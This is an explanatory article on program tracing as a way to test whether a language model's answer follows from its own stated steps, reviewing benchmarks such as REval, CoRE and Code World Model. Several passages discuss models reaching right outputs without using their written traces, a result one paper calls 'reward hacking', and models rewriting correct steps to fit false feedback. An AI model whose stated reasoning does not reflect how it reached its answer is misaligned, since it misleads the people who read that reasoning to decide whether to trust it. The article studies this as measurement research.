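# Program Tracing as a Test of Whether an AI Model's Answer Follows from Its Own Steps

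## What a program trace is and what it lets a tester check

Program tracing means following a computer program as it runs and recording the values it holds in memory at each step. Programmers do this to find bugs, and researchers also use it to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher gives the model a short program and an input, then asks it for the output and some of the intermediate values without letting it run the code. A computer then runs the same program to show which of the model's values are correct. The computer can also check whether the model's output follows from the model's own intermediate values, whether or not those values are correct.

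Whether an answer follows from its steps also matters outside programming. Many models now write a chain of thought, text that works through the problem before the answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. People read that text to judge whether to trust the answer, but it is much less useful for this if the model didn't get the answer from it. The question is easier to study in code because a machine can carry out the remaining steps exactly, which no machine can do for ordinary prose.

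### States, transition rules and traces

A program is a list of instructions, and an interpreter is software that carries them out. This function, in the language Python, adds up the even numbers in a list and doubles the total:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
    return total * 2
```

Given the list [1, 4, 6], the loop takes each number in turn. The 1 is odd, so the total stays at 0. Adding 4 brings the total to 4, and adding 6 brings it to 10. The last line doubles the total, so the output is 20.

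A program's state is the values of all its variables and its place in the code at one moment of a run. Just after the loop processes the 4, for instance, n is 4, the total is 4, and the loop is about to move to the 6. The transition rule determines which states can come next. Python's language definition supplies this rule, and the interpreter applies it. A program is deterministic if each state has exactly one possible next state, so two runs on the same input pass through the same states.

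The execution trace is the ordered list of states that a program passes through on a given input. The totals 0, 4, 10 are an excerpt from it, showing one variable at the end of each turn of the loop. A true trace is easy to get. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes Python's built-in hook, which calls a function of the tester's choosing whenever the run reaches a new line, enters or leaves a function, or hits an error. Python passes that function the local variables and the current line. A tester who wants less than the whole trace can use a state probe, a question about one intermediate value or branch, such as "what is the total once the loop has dealt with the 4?"

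### Four responses to one question

Suppose a tester asks for the total after each number and for the final output, and gets these four responses.

| Predicted totals | Predicted output | Is the output correct? | Are the states true? | Does the output follow from the states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 10 | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 4, 11 | 22 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 4, 11 | 20 | yes | no | no |
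| 0, 4, 10 | 22 | no | yes | no |

The last three columns show answer correctness (whether the final output matches the true one), trace validity (whether every stated step is right according to the problem and its rules), and coherence (whether the final output follows from the states the model predicted, even if those states are wrong).

A little notation makes the relations between them exact. Let $s_t$ be the true state at moment $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ the state the model predicts, and $\hat{y}$ the output it predicts. Let $R(s)$ be what the program outputs if it carries on from state $s$. Then:

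- the answer is correct if $\hat{y} = R(s_t)$;
- the trace is valid if $\hat{s}_t = s_t$ at every moment the tester asks about;
- the response is coherent if $\hat{y} = R(\hat{s}_t)$.

Valid states and coherence together therefore guarantee a correct answer, because $\hat{s}_t$ and $s_t$ are then the same. Neither is enough alone, as the table shows. A correct and coherent response can still rest on false states. The doubling example doesn't show this, because different totals always give different outputs. But if the last line reported only whether the total exceeds 5, a false 11 would give the same "yes" as the true 10. Most programs discard information like this somewhere, so a correct output is fairly weak evidence of valid states.

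Scoring these responses by output alone gives odd results. The totals 0, 4, 11 with output 22 score zero because of one slip in addition, even though the doubling is correct. The totals 0, 4, 10 with output 22 also score zero, but here the addition is correct and only the last step is wrong. The totals 0, 4, 11 with output 20 get full marks, though this response is arguably the most worrying of the three, since doubling 11 does not give 20. Either the model made two slips that happened to cancel, or it got the 20 by some other route.

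Whether a model took that other route is a question of faithfulness, which means that the stated steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. The table has no column for faithfulness because the text of a response cannot show it. A model might compute the answer directly as twice the sum of 4 and 6, and write the totals 0, 4, 10 without using them. The response would be correct, valid and coherent, but unfaithful. A model might also use its 10 but double it incorrectly, which would make the response incoherent but perhaps faithful. A faithful response can also be wrong, as when a model reaches 22 because it used its false 11.

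### Resuming the run from the model's own state

For code, a tester can check coherence directly. The procedure is short:

1. Ask the model for the state at some point in the run, and for the output.
2. Load the predicted state into an interpreter, at that same point in the code.
3. Let the interpreter run the rest of the program.
4. Compare the result with the output the model predicted.

Ordinary debugging tools already do most of this. Beck and colleagues note that programmers stop a run at a chosen line, inspect or change the variables, and step onward. Here the tester overwrites the true total with the model's, without needing to know whether the model's total is right. If the model's total after the loop is 11, the interpreter returns 22, so a predicted output of 22 follows from that total and a prediction of 20 does not. If the model's total is 10, the interpreter returns 20, so a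 prediction of 22 does not follow.

The result depends on which state the tester loads. Suppose a response lists the totals 0, 5, 10 and the output 20. If the tester resumes the program from the final 10, it returns 20 and the response looks coherent. If the tester resumes it from the 5, it adds 6, doubles 11 and returns 22. A single resumed run tests only the steps from the loaded state to the end, so a careful tester would resume from each state the response lists.

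It also matters whether the state is complete. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) point out that Python does not keep a loop's position among the local variables, so a list of variables can leave it unclear how far the loop has got. They therefore added an explicit count of the loop's iterations. In the running example, on the input [4, 4, 6], a predicted state of "n is 4, total is 5" fits both the moment after the first number and the moment after the second. The function returns 30 if resumed from the earlier moment and 22 if resumed from the later one. Without the count, the tester could call the same response coherent or incoherent.

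Averaged over many questions, the comparison gives a coherence rate. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, computed one for 12 openly available models on short Python functions. Each model wrote a trace and then an output, and the researchers counted how often the output equalled what the trace implied:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,C(\hat{m}_i)=\hat{y}_i\,\right]$$

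Here $\hat{m}_i$ is the model's trace for question $i$, $C$ is the fixed procedure that works out the implied output, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rates ran from 23% for a small Llama model to 74% for the largest Qwen model. The models answered without a long chain of thought (the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode), so reasoning models would probably score higher. As Somov and colleagues acknowledge, a low rate may also just mean that the model finds the last computation hard.

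A high rate does not establish faithfulness. When the researchers edited the traces, the large Qwen model's output matched both its original trace and the edited one in only 16% of cases. Some edits put a false value into a true trace while the model could still read the program, so ignoring them was arguably sensible. But ignoring them still suggests that the model could get its answer directly from the code and rely little on the trace.

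Checking for coherence is also a poor way to catch plain errors, because a trace that wrongly gives the sum as 11 and then doubles it correctly still passes. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that checking a reasoning trace against itself cannot detect most failures. It proposes extracting a program from the trace, running that program on a changed version of the question, and comparing the result with the same model's answer to the changed question. In the running example, a tester would take "add the even numbers, then double" from the model's steps, change the 6 to an 8, and check whether the model now answers 24.

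Researchers sometimes want reasoning that is wrong but coherent. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates several flawed lines of reasoning that could each explain a student's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. To test one, the researchers hide its final answer and ask a language model to continue the student's logic without correcting it. They call the result "forward consistency". The test is like resuming a program partway through, but the steps are in words and a language model replaces the interpreter. An interpreter would continue from a wrong value without correcting it, but the model may fix the student's mistake and reach the correct answer, so the researchers count those cases separately.

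### From *Learning to Execute* to CRUXEval

In early work on predicting program runs, models predicted only the output. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a small neural network to read a program one character at a time and then write the number it prints. One of their programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500, and prints the result plus 7567, so the correct output is 25011. They restricted the programs to addition, subtraction, limited multiplication, if-statements, and unnested loops so that each program could be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with a fixed amount of memory.

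Even so, training worked well only with a mixture of easy and hard programs. Zaremba and Sutskever also warn that their accuracy figures overstate the network's ability. They supplied the correct earlier digits of the answer when scoring each digit, so an early mistake could not affect the later ones. When the network wrote 25011, a tester had only that answer to examine and could not check intermediate values, such as j after the loop.

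In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) made intermediate states visible by training language models to write their working into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For the sum 29 + 57, the scratchpad holds the digits and carries of ordinary long addition. For a Python program, it holds the trace, which lists each line in the order it was executed, followed by the values of the local variables. They wanted to improve accuracy, since a model that writes down intermediate results does not have to do the whole computation at once.

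The scratchpad method worked when the model had enough training data. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model got every test case right on 5% of problems, compared with 10% for a model that predicted outputs directly. After training on many more traces, the best scratchpad model reached 26.6%. Nye and colleagues also scored the output and the trace separately, which the earlier work could not do. The best model got the output right in 46.0% of individual test cases and the entire trace right in 41.9%. An exact trace includes the right final value, so in about 4% of cases the model reached the right output despite an error in its trace. The two scores do not show how many of those cases were incoherent and how many involved an error that made no difference to the program's output.

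Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) turned output prediction into a standard benchmark, *CRUXEval*, which went back to scoring only the input or output of a run. They had a language model write a large number of small Python functions, ran them to get the true outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. They filtered out heavy arithmetic, randomness and anything else that a good programmer could not work out in a minute or so. In one task, the model being tested sees the function and the input and predicts the output. In the other, it sees the output instead of the input and must find any input that produces it, so for the running example [10] would do as well as [1, 4, 6].

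GPT-4, then the strongest model tested, predicted 63% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote a chain of thought first. These intermediate steps did not count toward the score. Gu and colleagues observed that each step in output prediction corresponds to an operation with a known right result, so a tester can find exactly where the reasoning failed. They left systematic checking of the steps to others. Later benchmarks include questions about intermediate states, among them REval, from Chen, Li and colleagues' *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024), and *CoRE* (2026).

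Models have since improved greatly, but more at predicting outputs than states. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends the CRUXEval task to 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, where one loop may run a thousand times. The best setting tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. When asked for several variables at once on the longer runs, it got them all right in 65.5% of cases partway through the loop and 63.5% just after it. The model answered each question in a fresh session, so a correct output and an incorrect state for the same program came from separate attempts.

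## Benchmarks that ask about states and outputs in separate questions

Two benchmarks, REval and CoRE, each combine a model's answers about states and its answers about outputs into one consistency score. In both benchmarks the model answers each question separately, and the score depends only on which answers are correct. The scores therefore don't measure coherence (whether the output follows from the model's own states), although their names suggest that they do.

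### REval's four questions

Chen and colleagues released REval in 2024 and presented it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025. They took Python programs from two existing collections, ran them on test inputs, and recorded the line reached and the local variables at each step. REval then picks a line in a program and asks the model four things:

1. Does this line run on this input?
2. What are the value and type of this variable just after the line runs?
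3. Which line runs next?
4. What is the output?

The function from the previous section adds up the even numbers in a list and doubles the total. A benchmark could give it the input [1, 4] and ask about the line that adds n to the total. That line runs because 4 is even. The total is then 4, an integer. Python next returns to the loop line to check for another number, and the output is 8.

Chen and colleagues argue that each answer requires the knowledge behind the one before it. To know a variable's value after a line, a model must know whether the line runs at all. That value can decide which branch the program takes next, and the output depends on the path taken. So a model that fails one question should fail the later ones too. Writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, in the order of the questions, they give credit to four patterns:

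| Pattern | Credit |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1/2 |
| 1100 | 1/4 |
| 1000 | 1/8 |

Every other pattern earns nothing. The benchmark score is the average credit multiplied by 100.

The pattern 0000 also earns nothing, even though the argument implies that a model that fails the first question should fail the rest. Chen and colleagues exclude it, presumably so that a model can't score well by getting everything wrong, but this means the score depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

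It also ranks some responses in the opposite order from coherence. Here are four possible sets of answers about the input [1, 4]:

| Does the line run? | Total | Next line | Output | Pattern | Credit | Does the output follow from the stated total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 4 | loop line | 8 | 1111 | 1 | yes |
| yes | 4 | loop line | 10 | 1110 | 1/2 | no |
| yes | 5 | loop line | 10 | 1010 | 0 | yes |
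| yes | 5 | loop line | 8 | 1011 | 0 | no |

Suppose a program computes a total of 4, doubles it and returns 8. When the total and the output are scored separately, a model that answers 4 and 10 gets half credit even though 10 is not double 4, while a model that answers 5 and 10 gets no credit even though its output is what the program would return from a total of 5.

### How much of the score is accuracy

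The published results are for models from early 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues found an average accuracy of 44.4% on the four questions and an average consistency score of 10.3. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with an accuracy of 75.0% and a consistency score of 42.5. Chen and colleagues concluded that most models behave inconsistently.

But a score of 42.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would get if its four answers had nothing to do with each other. Chen and colleagues don't give that figure, but their accuracies are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-4-Turbo was right 88.4% of the time on whether the line runs, 71.4% on the variable, 57.7% on the next line and 82.6% on the output. If these results were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be

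$$0.884 \times 0.714 \times 0.577 \times 0.826 \approx 0.301$$

The same method gives about 0.063 for 1110, 0.046 for 1100 and 0.019 for 1000. Weighting each by its credit gives

$$100\left(0.301 + \frac{0.063}{2} + \frac{0.046}{4} + \frac{0.019}{8}\right) \approx 34.6$$

So GPT-4-Turbo would have scored about 34.6 with no connection between its answers beyond how often each was right. The estimate is approximate, partly because REval counts output accuracy once per program and input, and the other accuracies once per question. Here is the same calculation for some of the other models:

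| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Reported score | Estimated score if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 75.0 | 42.5 | 34.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.7 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 51.0 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Base | 35.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Accuracy alone explains most of each model's score and essentially all of the score of the weakest model in the table. This fits the correlation of 0.94 that Chen and colleagues report between the score and average accuracy. Mistral is a partial exception because it scores well above CodeLlama-34B despite a lower average accuracy. It would lead by only half a point if each model's answers were independent of one another.

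GPT-4-Turbo's 8-point gain over the estimate might come from the model using the program's state to work out the output, but it could also come from some programs being easier than others. Suppose half the programs are easy and half are hard, and a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time for easy programs and 50% of the time for hard ones. Its overall accuracy on each question is 70%. Four independent answers at 70% accuracy would score 30.5, but this model would score 40.6, even though its answers about any given program are independent of each other. Differences in difficulty can therefore produce a gain at least as large as GPT-4-Turbo's.

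### Correct outputs without the path

The order of the questions is also a problem. Chen and colleagues expected each question to be harder than the last, but on average the models got 61.8% of outputs right and only 19.4% of next lines. A model that gets the output right and the next line wrong scores zero on that item. This must have happened to GPT-4-Turbo on at least 25% of items, because that is the gap between its output and next-line accuracies. Even if its right answers had overlapped as favorably as possible, it could not have scored above about 62.

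One of REval's examples suggests why outputs are easier to predict. The function finds the largest prime factor of a number, and the input is 15. REval asks which line runs after the one that updates the largest factor found so far. The right answer is the loop line, because there are still numbers to try, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-34B both chose the return line at the end. A model can still work out that the output is 5 without following the loop, because the function is called `largest_prime_factor` and a description at the top explains what it does.

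I wouldn't call that inconsistent, and a person in a hurry would do the same. But it means the model can get the output without the knowledge REval treats as a prerequisite.

Training results are consistent with this. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it for predicting outputs from inputs and inputs from outputs. Its accuracy on REval's output question rose from 60.3% to 77.3%, but its accuracy on the next-line question rose only from 49.7% to 50.4%. Next-line accuracy reached 73.0% when they first trained the model on worked examples and then also rewarded correct answers about intermediate steps. That version beat GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 figures on three of the four questions. They report the four accuracies separately and don't compute the consistency score, but leaving it out loses little information if the score mostly tracks accuracy.

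### CoRE's many versions of one program

*CoRE* (2026) also asks about states and outputs separately, and it tests whether a model can handle the same task written in different ways. Seven language models wrote solutions to a large pool of programming problems. The researchers kept solutions that passed the tests, contained enough branching, and differed enough in wording from other solutions to the same problem. This left 255 programs for 60 problems, about four each.

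For the output part of the score, a model passes a problem only if it predicts the right output for every version of the program on every test input. There are 1,978 such predictions, or about 33 per problem. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only about 72% of the problems.

The state part has 243 probes. Language models, instructed to find the step most likely to cause an error, wrote them from recorded traces, and human experts checked them. In one probe, the program goes through a list and replaces each number after the first. It multiplies the number by a factor, adds the number before it in the list, and keeps the last digit. The question is what value the program assigns to the second position when the list is [1, 5, 9] and the factor is 2. The answer is 1, the last digit of 5 × 2 + 1 = 11.

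For each problem $P$, the combined score is

$$\text{RCS}(P) = I(P) \times W(P)$$

where $I(P)$ is 1 if the model predicts every output correctly and 0 otherwise, and $W(P)$ is the share of the problem's probes that it answers correctly. RCS stands for "Reasoning Consistency Score".

The output part has a weakness as a test of tracing because all the versions of a program compute the same function. A model that recognizes the task could pass every version by working out the answer without following the code, so $I(P)$ can reward the kind of shortcut that the probes are meant to expose. The models did not ignore the code entirely, since each family did best on programs written by its own family. This effect was small for OpenAI's models, which scored 98.2% on OpenAI-written code and about 97% on the rest.

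### "Superficial execution" and the effect of the prompt

*CoRE* tested eight models, with and without a request to work through the program step by step. These are the results for four of them, as averages over problems:

| Model | Prompt | Every output right (%) | Probes right (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | direct answer | 84.62 | 18.96 | 15.93 |
| GPT-5 | chain of thought | 87.91 | 64.93 | 55.75 |
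| o3 | direct answer | 83.52 | 9.73 | 8.90 |
| o3 | chain of thought | 82.42 | 67.60 | 54.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | direct answer | 56.04 | 67.95 | 40.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | chain of thought | 64.84 | 64.76 | 41.94 |
| Claude 3.7 | direct answer | 12.09 | 61.90 | 6.81 |
| Claude 3.7 | chain of thought | 56.04 | 63.00 | 37.53 |

The most striking results are GPT-5's direct answers, which were correct for every output on 84.62% of problems but for only 18.96% of probes. *CoRE* calls this "superficial execution", meaning that a model reaches the correct output without reasoning accurately about the states in between, and attributes it to shortcuts.

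The other models' results make this reading less convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4.5 and Claude 3.7 all scored above 60% on the same probes when answering directly, though all four were much worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. Claude 3.7 got every output right on only 12.09% of problems. If the probe scores measured how well each model follows a program, Claude 3.7 would be over three times as good as GPT-5 at doing so, which seems unlikely.

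The prompt may explain part of the difference. In *CoRE*'s direct prompt, the model must complete a line of code with the function's output, written as a plain value. The paper prints no separate prompt for the probes. If the probes used similar instructions, some models may have given the final output instead of the value from the middle of the run, or given a correct value in a form that the scoring rejected.

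The results on logic probes fit this explanation. *CoRE* illustrates these probes with a question about whether a condition is true or false, and guessing would get half of such questions right. With direct answers, o3 got 10.48% of logic probes right and GPT-5 got 25.00%. These figures are low enough to make it a serious possibility that the models answered in the wrong form, but they don't prove it, because some logic probes probably ask for a number.

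With a chain of thought, GPT-5's probe accuracy rose to 64.93%, while its output result rose only from 84.62% to 87.91%. Superficial execution would explain this pattern, since the outputs apparently never depended on whatever the model was getting wrong in the probes. A problem with the probe prompt would also explain it. Repeating the direct condition with a prompt written for the probes would help distinguish between these explanations.

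Some gap between accuracy on outputs and on probes remains even with a chain of thought, but it is weak evidence of shortcuts. The probes target the steps most likely to cause errors, while the outputs include every test case, easy or hard. Seven of the eight models also scored between 63% and 68% on the probes, even though the share of problems on which they got every output right ranged from 34% to 88%. Because such different models scored so similarly, I suspect that some of the probes are unclear, or at least that they measure something other than skill at tracing.

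*CoRE* also reports evidence from a method in which the model reviews its answer and revises it after feedback. The feedback sometimes marked a correct output as incorrect, and the models then readily changed correct intermediate steps. This bears more directly on whether the steps support the answer, because the models changed the steps to fit a verdict on the answer. However, being told that a final answer is wrong does give some reason to doubt the steps that led to it.

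### Whether the two answers belong together

The combined score is meant to show whether a model's correct outputs depend on correct states. If they do, the model should do better on the probes for problems where it gets every output right, and its combined score should be higher than the product of the two averages. For GPT-5 with direct answers, the product is 16.0% (84.62% × 18.96%) and the reported score is 15.93%. With a chain of thought, the product is 57.1% and the reported score is 55.75%. So GPT-5's success on a problem's outputs was almost unrelated to its success on that problem's probes.

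This is less surprising given how few probes there are. With 243 probes and 1,978 output predictions, at most about one prediction in eight can have a probe about the same run. The score therefore usually multiplies a result about some runs of a program by a result about other runs. *CoRE*'s public data stores the output questions and the probes in separate files.

Neither benchmark tests coherence by running the rest of the program from the state the model predicted. A tester could try this with the model's existing answers by putting its value for one variable into the otherwise true state, running the program from there, and comparing the result with the model's separate answer about the output. The most informative cases would be those where the model's state is wrong, because a correct state and a correct output always agree. GPT-4-Turbo got 28.6% of REval's variable questions wrong,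 and REval gives those cases at most an eighth of a point.

Even then, the test would be rougher than one based on a full trace. Each question covers only one variable, so the tester has to assume that the model had the others right. Loops can also make a correct answer ambiguous. On the input [1, 4, 6], the line that checks whether n is even runs three times. After the 1, Python goes back to the loop line, and after the 4 or the 6 it goes on to the addition. REval accepts either as the next line, so a correct answer doesn't show which pass through the loop the answer was based on.

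Separate questions also leave the cause of a mismatch unclear. The model might have worked out the total by following the code and the output by recognizing the task, or it might have made a random error in one answer. Chen and colleagues used a sampling setting that makes a model's answers vary between attempts, so some mismatches would appear even if a tester asked the same question twice.

Asking separately is still useful because a request for the states can change how the model reaches the output. A tester who wants to know how well the model predicts outputs unaided has to ask for the output alone. When Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-7B-Instruct reason step by step, its next-line accuracy rose from 10.8% to 21.4%, but its output accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.8%.

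When a model writes its states and its output in one trace, both answers come from the same attempt. However, getting better at writing such traces doesn't necessarily make a model better at answering separate questions. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model to write out the variables after each block of code. The share of blocks it completed correctly before its first error rose from 14.6% to 55.1%, but its accuracy on REval's separate next-line question fell from 47.2% to 44.5%.

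## Models that write out a whole execution trace

A tester can avoid the problems of separate questions by having the model write every state in order and then the output. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the output can depend on the states the model has already predicted.

A complete trace also lets the tester check every step. Let $T$ be the transition rule, so that $T(s)$ is the state that comes after $s$. The tester loads each predicted state into an interpreter, runs one line, and checks whether the result matches the next predicted state:

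$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = T(\hat{s}_t)$$

If every step follows from the one before and the trace starts from the true input, the whole trace is valid, because a correct step from a true state leads to another true state. So every invalid trace that starts from the true input has at least one step that doesn't follow from the one before. The steps after that error are often more informative than the error itself, because they show whether the model carried the false value forward or ended with the true answer anyway.

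Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared two ways of writing traces. When all the earlier states stayed in view, a small Llama model got 78.7% of CRUXEval outputs right, but got both the output and the steps right in only 75.5%. When the model saw only the current state, both figures were 73.3%, so it essentially never reached a right output through wrong steps. The prompt still included the program and the original input, so the model could have started again from those, but apparently it didn't. Its lower accuracy came mainly from string indexing, because it couldn't see the previous pass through a loop, which gives a hint about which character comes next.

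### Meta's Code World Model

Meta released Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. According to *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The traces alternate between the local variables and the line that runs next, and two dots replace any value that hasn't changed. For the function that adds up even numbers and doubles the total, a trace on the input [4] would look roughly like this:

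| Local variables | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| nums: [4] | `total = 0` |
| nums: .., total: 0 | `for n in nums:` |
| nums: .., total: .., n: 4 | `if n % 2 == 0:` |
| nums: .., total: .., n: .. | `total = total + n` |
| nums: .., total: 4, n: .. | `for n in nums:` |
| nums: .., total: .., n: .. | `return total * 2` |
| returned value: 8 | |

The model predicts both columns, so it must determine which line runs and what that line does. To resume the program from one of these rows, a tester must first fill in the dots from the rows above.

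On CRUXEval, Code World Model predicted 87.7% of outputs correctly when it wrote the full trace, and 58.1% when it used the same format but went straight to the returned value. Reasoning in words, which an interpreter can't check, was the most accurate method at 94.3%, though it used more than twice as much text. Before the last stage of training, the trace was more accurate, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for reasoning in words. That stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It greatly improved reasoning in words but barely changed the accuracy of traces.

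### How errors build up over a long trace

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets $n$ steps in a row right with probability $p^n$:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This formula is sometimes accurate. The version from Armengol-Estapé and colleagues that saw only the current state predicted 96.3% of single states correctly and needed an average of 8.3 lines per program. The formula gives $0.963^{8.3} \approx 0.73$, and the model got 73.3% of outputs right.

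But the same version simulated a binary counter for 14,055 steps without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, a model can make no more than about one error per 20,000 steps. The counter repeats a few simple operations, while most of the errors on CRUXEval involved indexing or manipulating strings. Accuracy per step seems to depend heavily on the kind of step, so a tester can't apply a figure from one kind of program to another.

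Shorter traces don't necessarily help either. A version that could jump up to ten lines ahead needed only 2.9 steps per program, but its output accuracy fell to 60.8%.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where Code World Model's traces go wrong. Strings were the largest problem, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers on CRUXEval but only 46% of the outputs. Rahmani then tested chains of simple functions. The model got all 70 five-function chains right when they used numbers, lists or other non-string data. On strings, it got 75% of two-function chains right but only 25% of five-function chains. It had averaged 95.3% on the string functions one at a time, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-function chains right.

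Rahmani attributes this to tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. The separator "-." is a single token on its own but not in "a-.-.b", and the model failed to split that string at the separator. Each operation can regroup the characters into different tokens. This explanation seems plausible, though longer chains also produce longer and stranger strings, which may be harder for other reasons.

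Some traces also failed because they reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens. This happened in only 0.8% of CRUXEval cases. On HumanEval, another set of short programs, it happened in 4.1% of cases, almost half of all failures.

Code World Model's most important failure for coherence came on programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because it wrote the wrong next line. In Rahmani's example, it writes a shuffle that isn't in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time and the model had to predict only the states, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 shuffles, which requires about 99.9% accuracy per step.

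So the model was good at working out what a line does but much worse at tracking where it was in the program. A tester has to resume the program from some point in the code, and a line the model invented doesn't correspond to any such point. The model's states may follow correctly from the lines it wrote even when those lines differ from the program's.

One way around this is to have the model choose only the next action and have a separate program apply it to the state, as in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026). Each new state then follows from the chosen action by construction, so only the choice can be wrong.

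### Right answers after wrong steps, and wrong answers after right ones

Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, in *GraphStateEval*, asked for more detailed states. They had a model run standard algorithms for exploring a network of points or finding the shortest paths through it. On every pass through the loop, the model had to write out the algorithm's entire memory, including the queue or stack of points still to visit and the set of points already visited. Nobody corrected the model's mistakes during the run, so an early one could affect everything after it.

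Only one model, Gemma 3 12B, was tested, on networks of 3 to 12 points. It traced simple chains of points almost perfectly, but got much worse on sparse random networks with more than about six points. On densely connected networks, where the search doesn't go as deep, it often stayed accurate up to about ten points. There was also a persistent gap between its final answers and its traces, with the model giving right answers after writing wrong states.

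Kapoor and colleagues call this "algorithmic reward hacking", which seems too strong. The test had no reward to hack, and many errors in a queue don't change the final answer. For example, two points at the same distance can often swap places without affecting any shortest path. A tester would have to resume the algorithm from the model's wrong queue to find out which answers were incoherent. The results also come from a single run, and Kapoor and colleagues describe them as exploratory.

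Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, studied reasoning models that traced programs in words. They gave four models 427 programs with 12 inputs each, and accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% depending on the model and the kind of input. They then read the reasoning behind the wrong outputs and sorted the errors into nine types. These are the totals for valid inputs, added up across the four models:

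| Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, such as arithmetic or counting | 670 | 48% |
| Indexing into a list or string | 127 | 9% |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | 8% |
| Skipping statements | 113 | 8% |
| Faulty logic or a missing check | 99 | 7% |
| Misreading the input | 97 | 7% |
| Following the wrong branch or loop | 89 | 6% |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | 4% |
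| Inventing values or error messages | 34 | 2% |

Misreporting is the clearest case of incoherence. In one example, Gemini correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but gave its answer as "aaayyyaab". Misreporting occurred in 116 of about 17,000 runs (0.7%). But Abdollahi and colleagues read only the reasoning behind wrong outputs, so the count leaves out any right answers that followed wrong steps.

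Many of the computation errors probably led to coherent wrong answers. Gemini once added 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 and got 9, then used the 9 in later steps. To see whether such errors could be fixed, the researchers computed the right value in Python, gave it to the model along with the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. This reduced 439 errors to 181. Some of the remaining failures were new mistakes, but in others the model didn't properly use the value it was given. If the new mistakes also carried forward consistently, a coherence check would catch only the failures to use the given value.

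### Changing the rules of the language

A model can also get a whole trace right by recalling what similar code usually does. With ordinary programs, it is hard to tell this from following the rules, because both give the same result. To separate the two, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models programs in a small version of the language C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does. In one condition, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that, for example, + subtracts, * divides and == means "not equal". In another, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the familiar ones but keep the usual meanings.

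Suppose the even-number function receives [1, 3, 6]. Under the usual rules, it adds the 6, doubles it and returns 12. Under the swapped rules, it picks out the odd numbers, subtracts them from 0 to get −4, and halves that to return −2. A model that relies on habit will answer 12, so its answer will differ from that of a model that follows the swapped rules.

The unfamiliar script is an important control. A model might do badly with swapped symbols because it struggles to apply any new list of rules. If so, it should also do badly with the unfamiliar script, where it has to look up the symbols but has no old meanings to ignore.

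The benchmark has three tasks. Models predict the final state of a program, list the rules that apply while the variables stay the same, or write the full trace of rules and states. These are the scores for short human-written programs, as percentages for usual, swapped and unfamiliar symbols, in that order:

| Model | Final state | Rules only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 96 / 98 | 32 / 35 / 35 |
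| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 79 / 99 | 80 / 81 / 81 | 17 / 15 / 17 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 63 / 95 | 80 / 72 / 67 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 7 / 86 | 49 / 44 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

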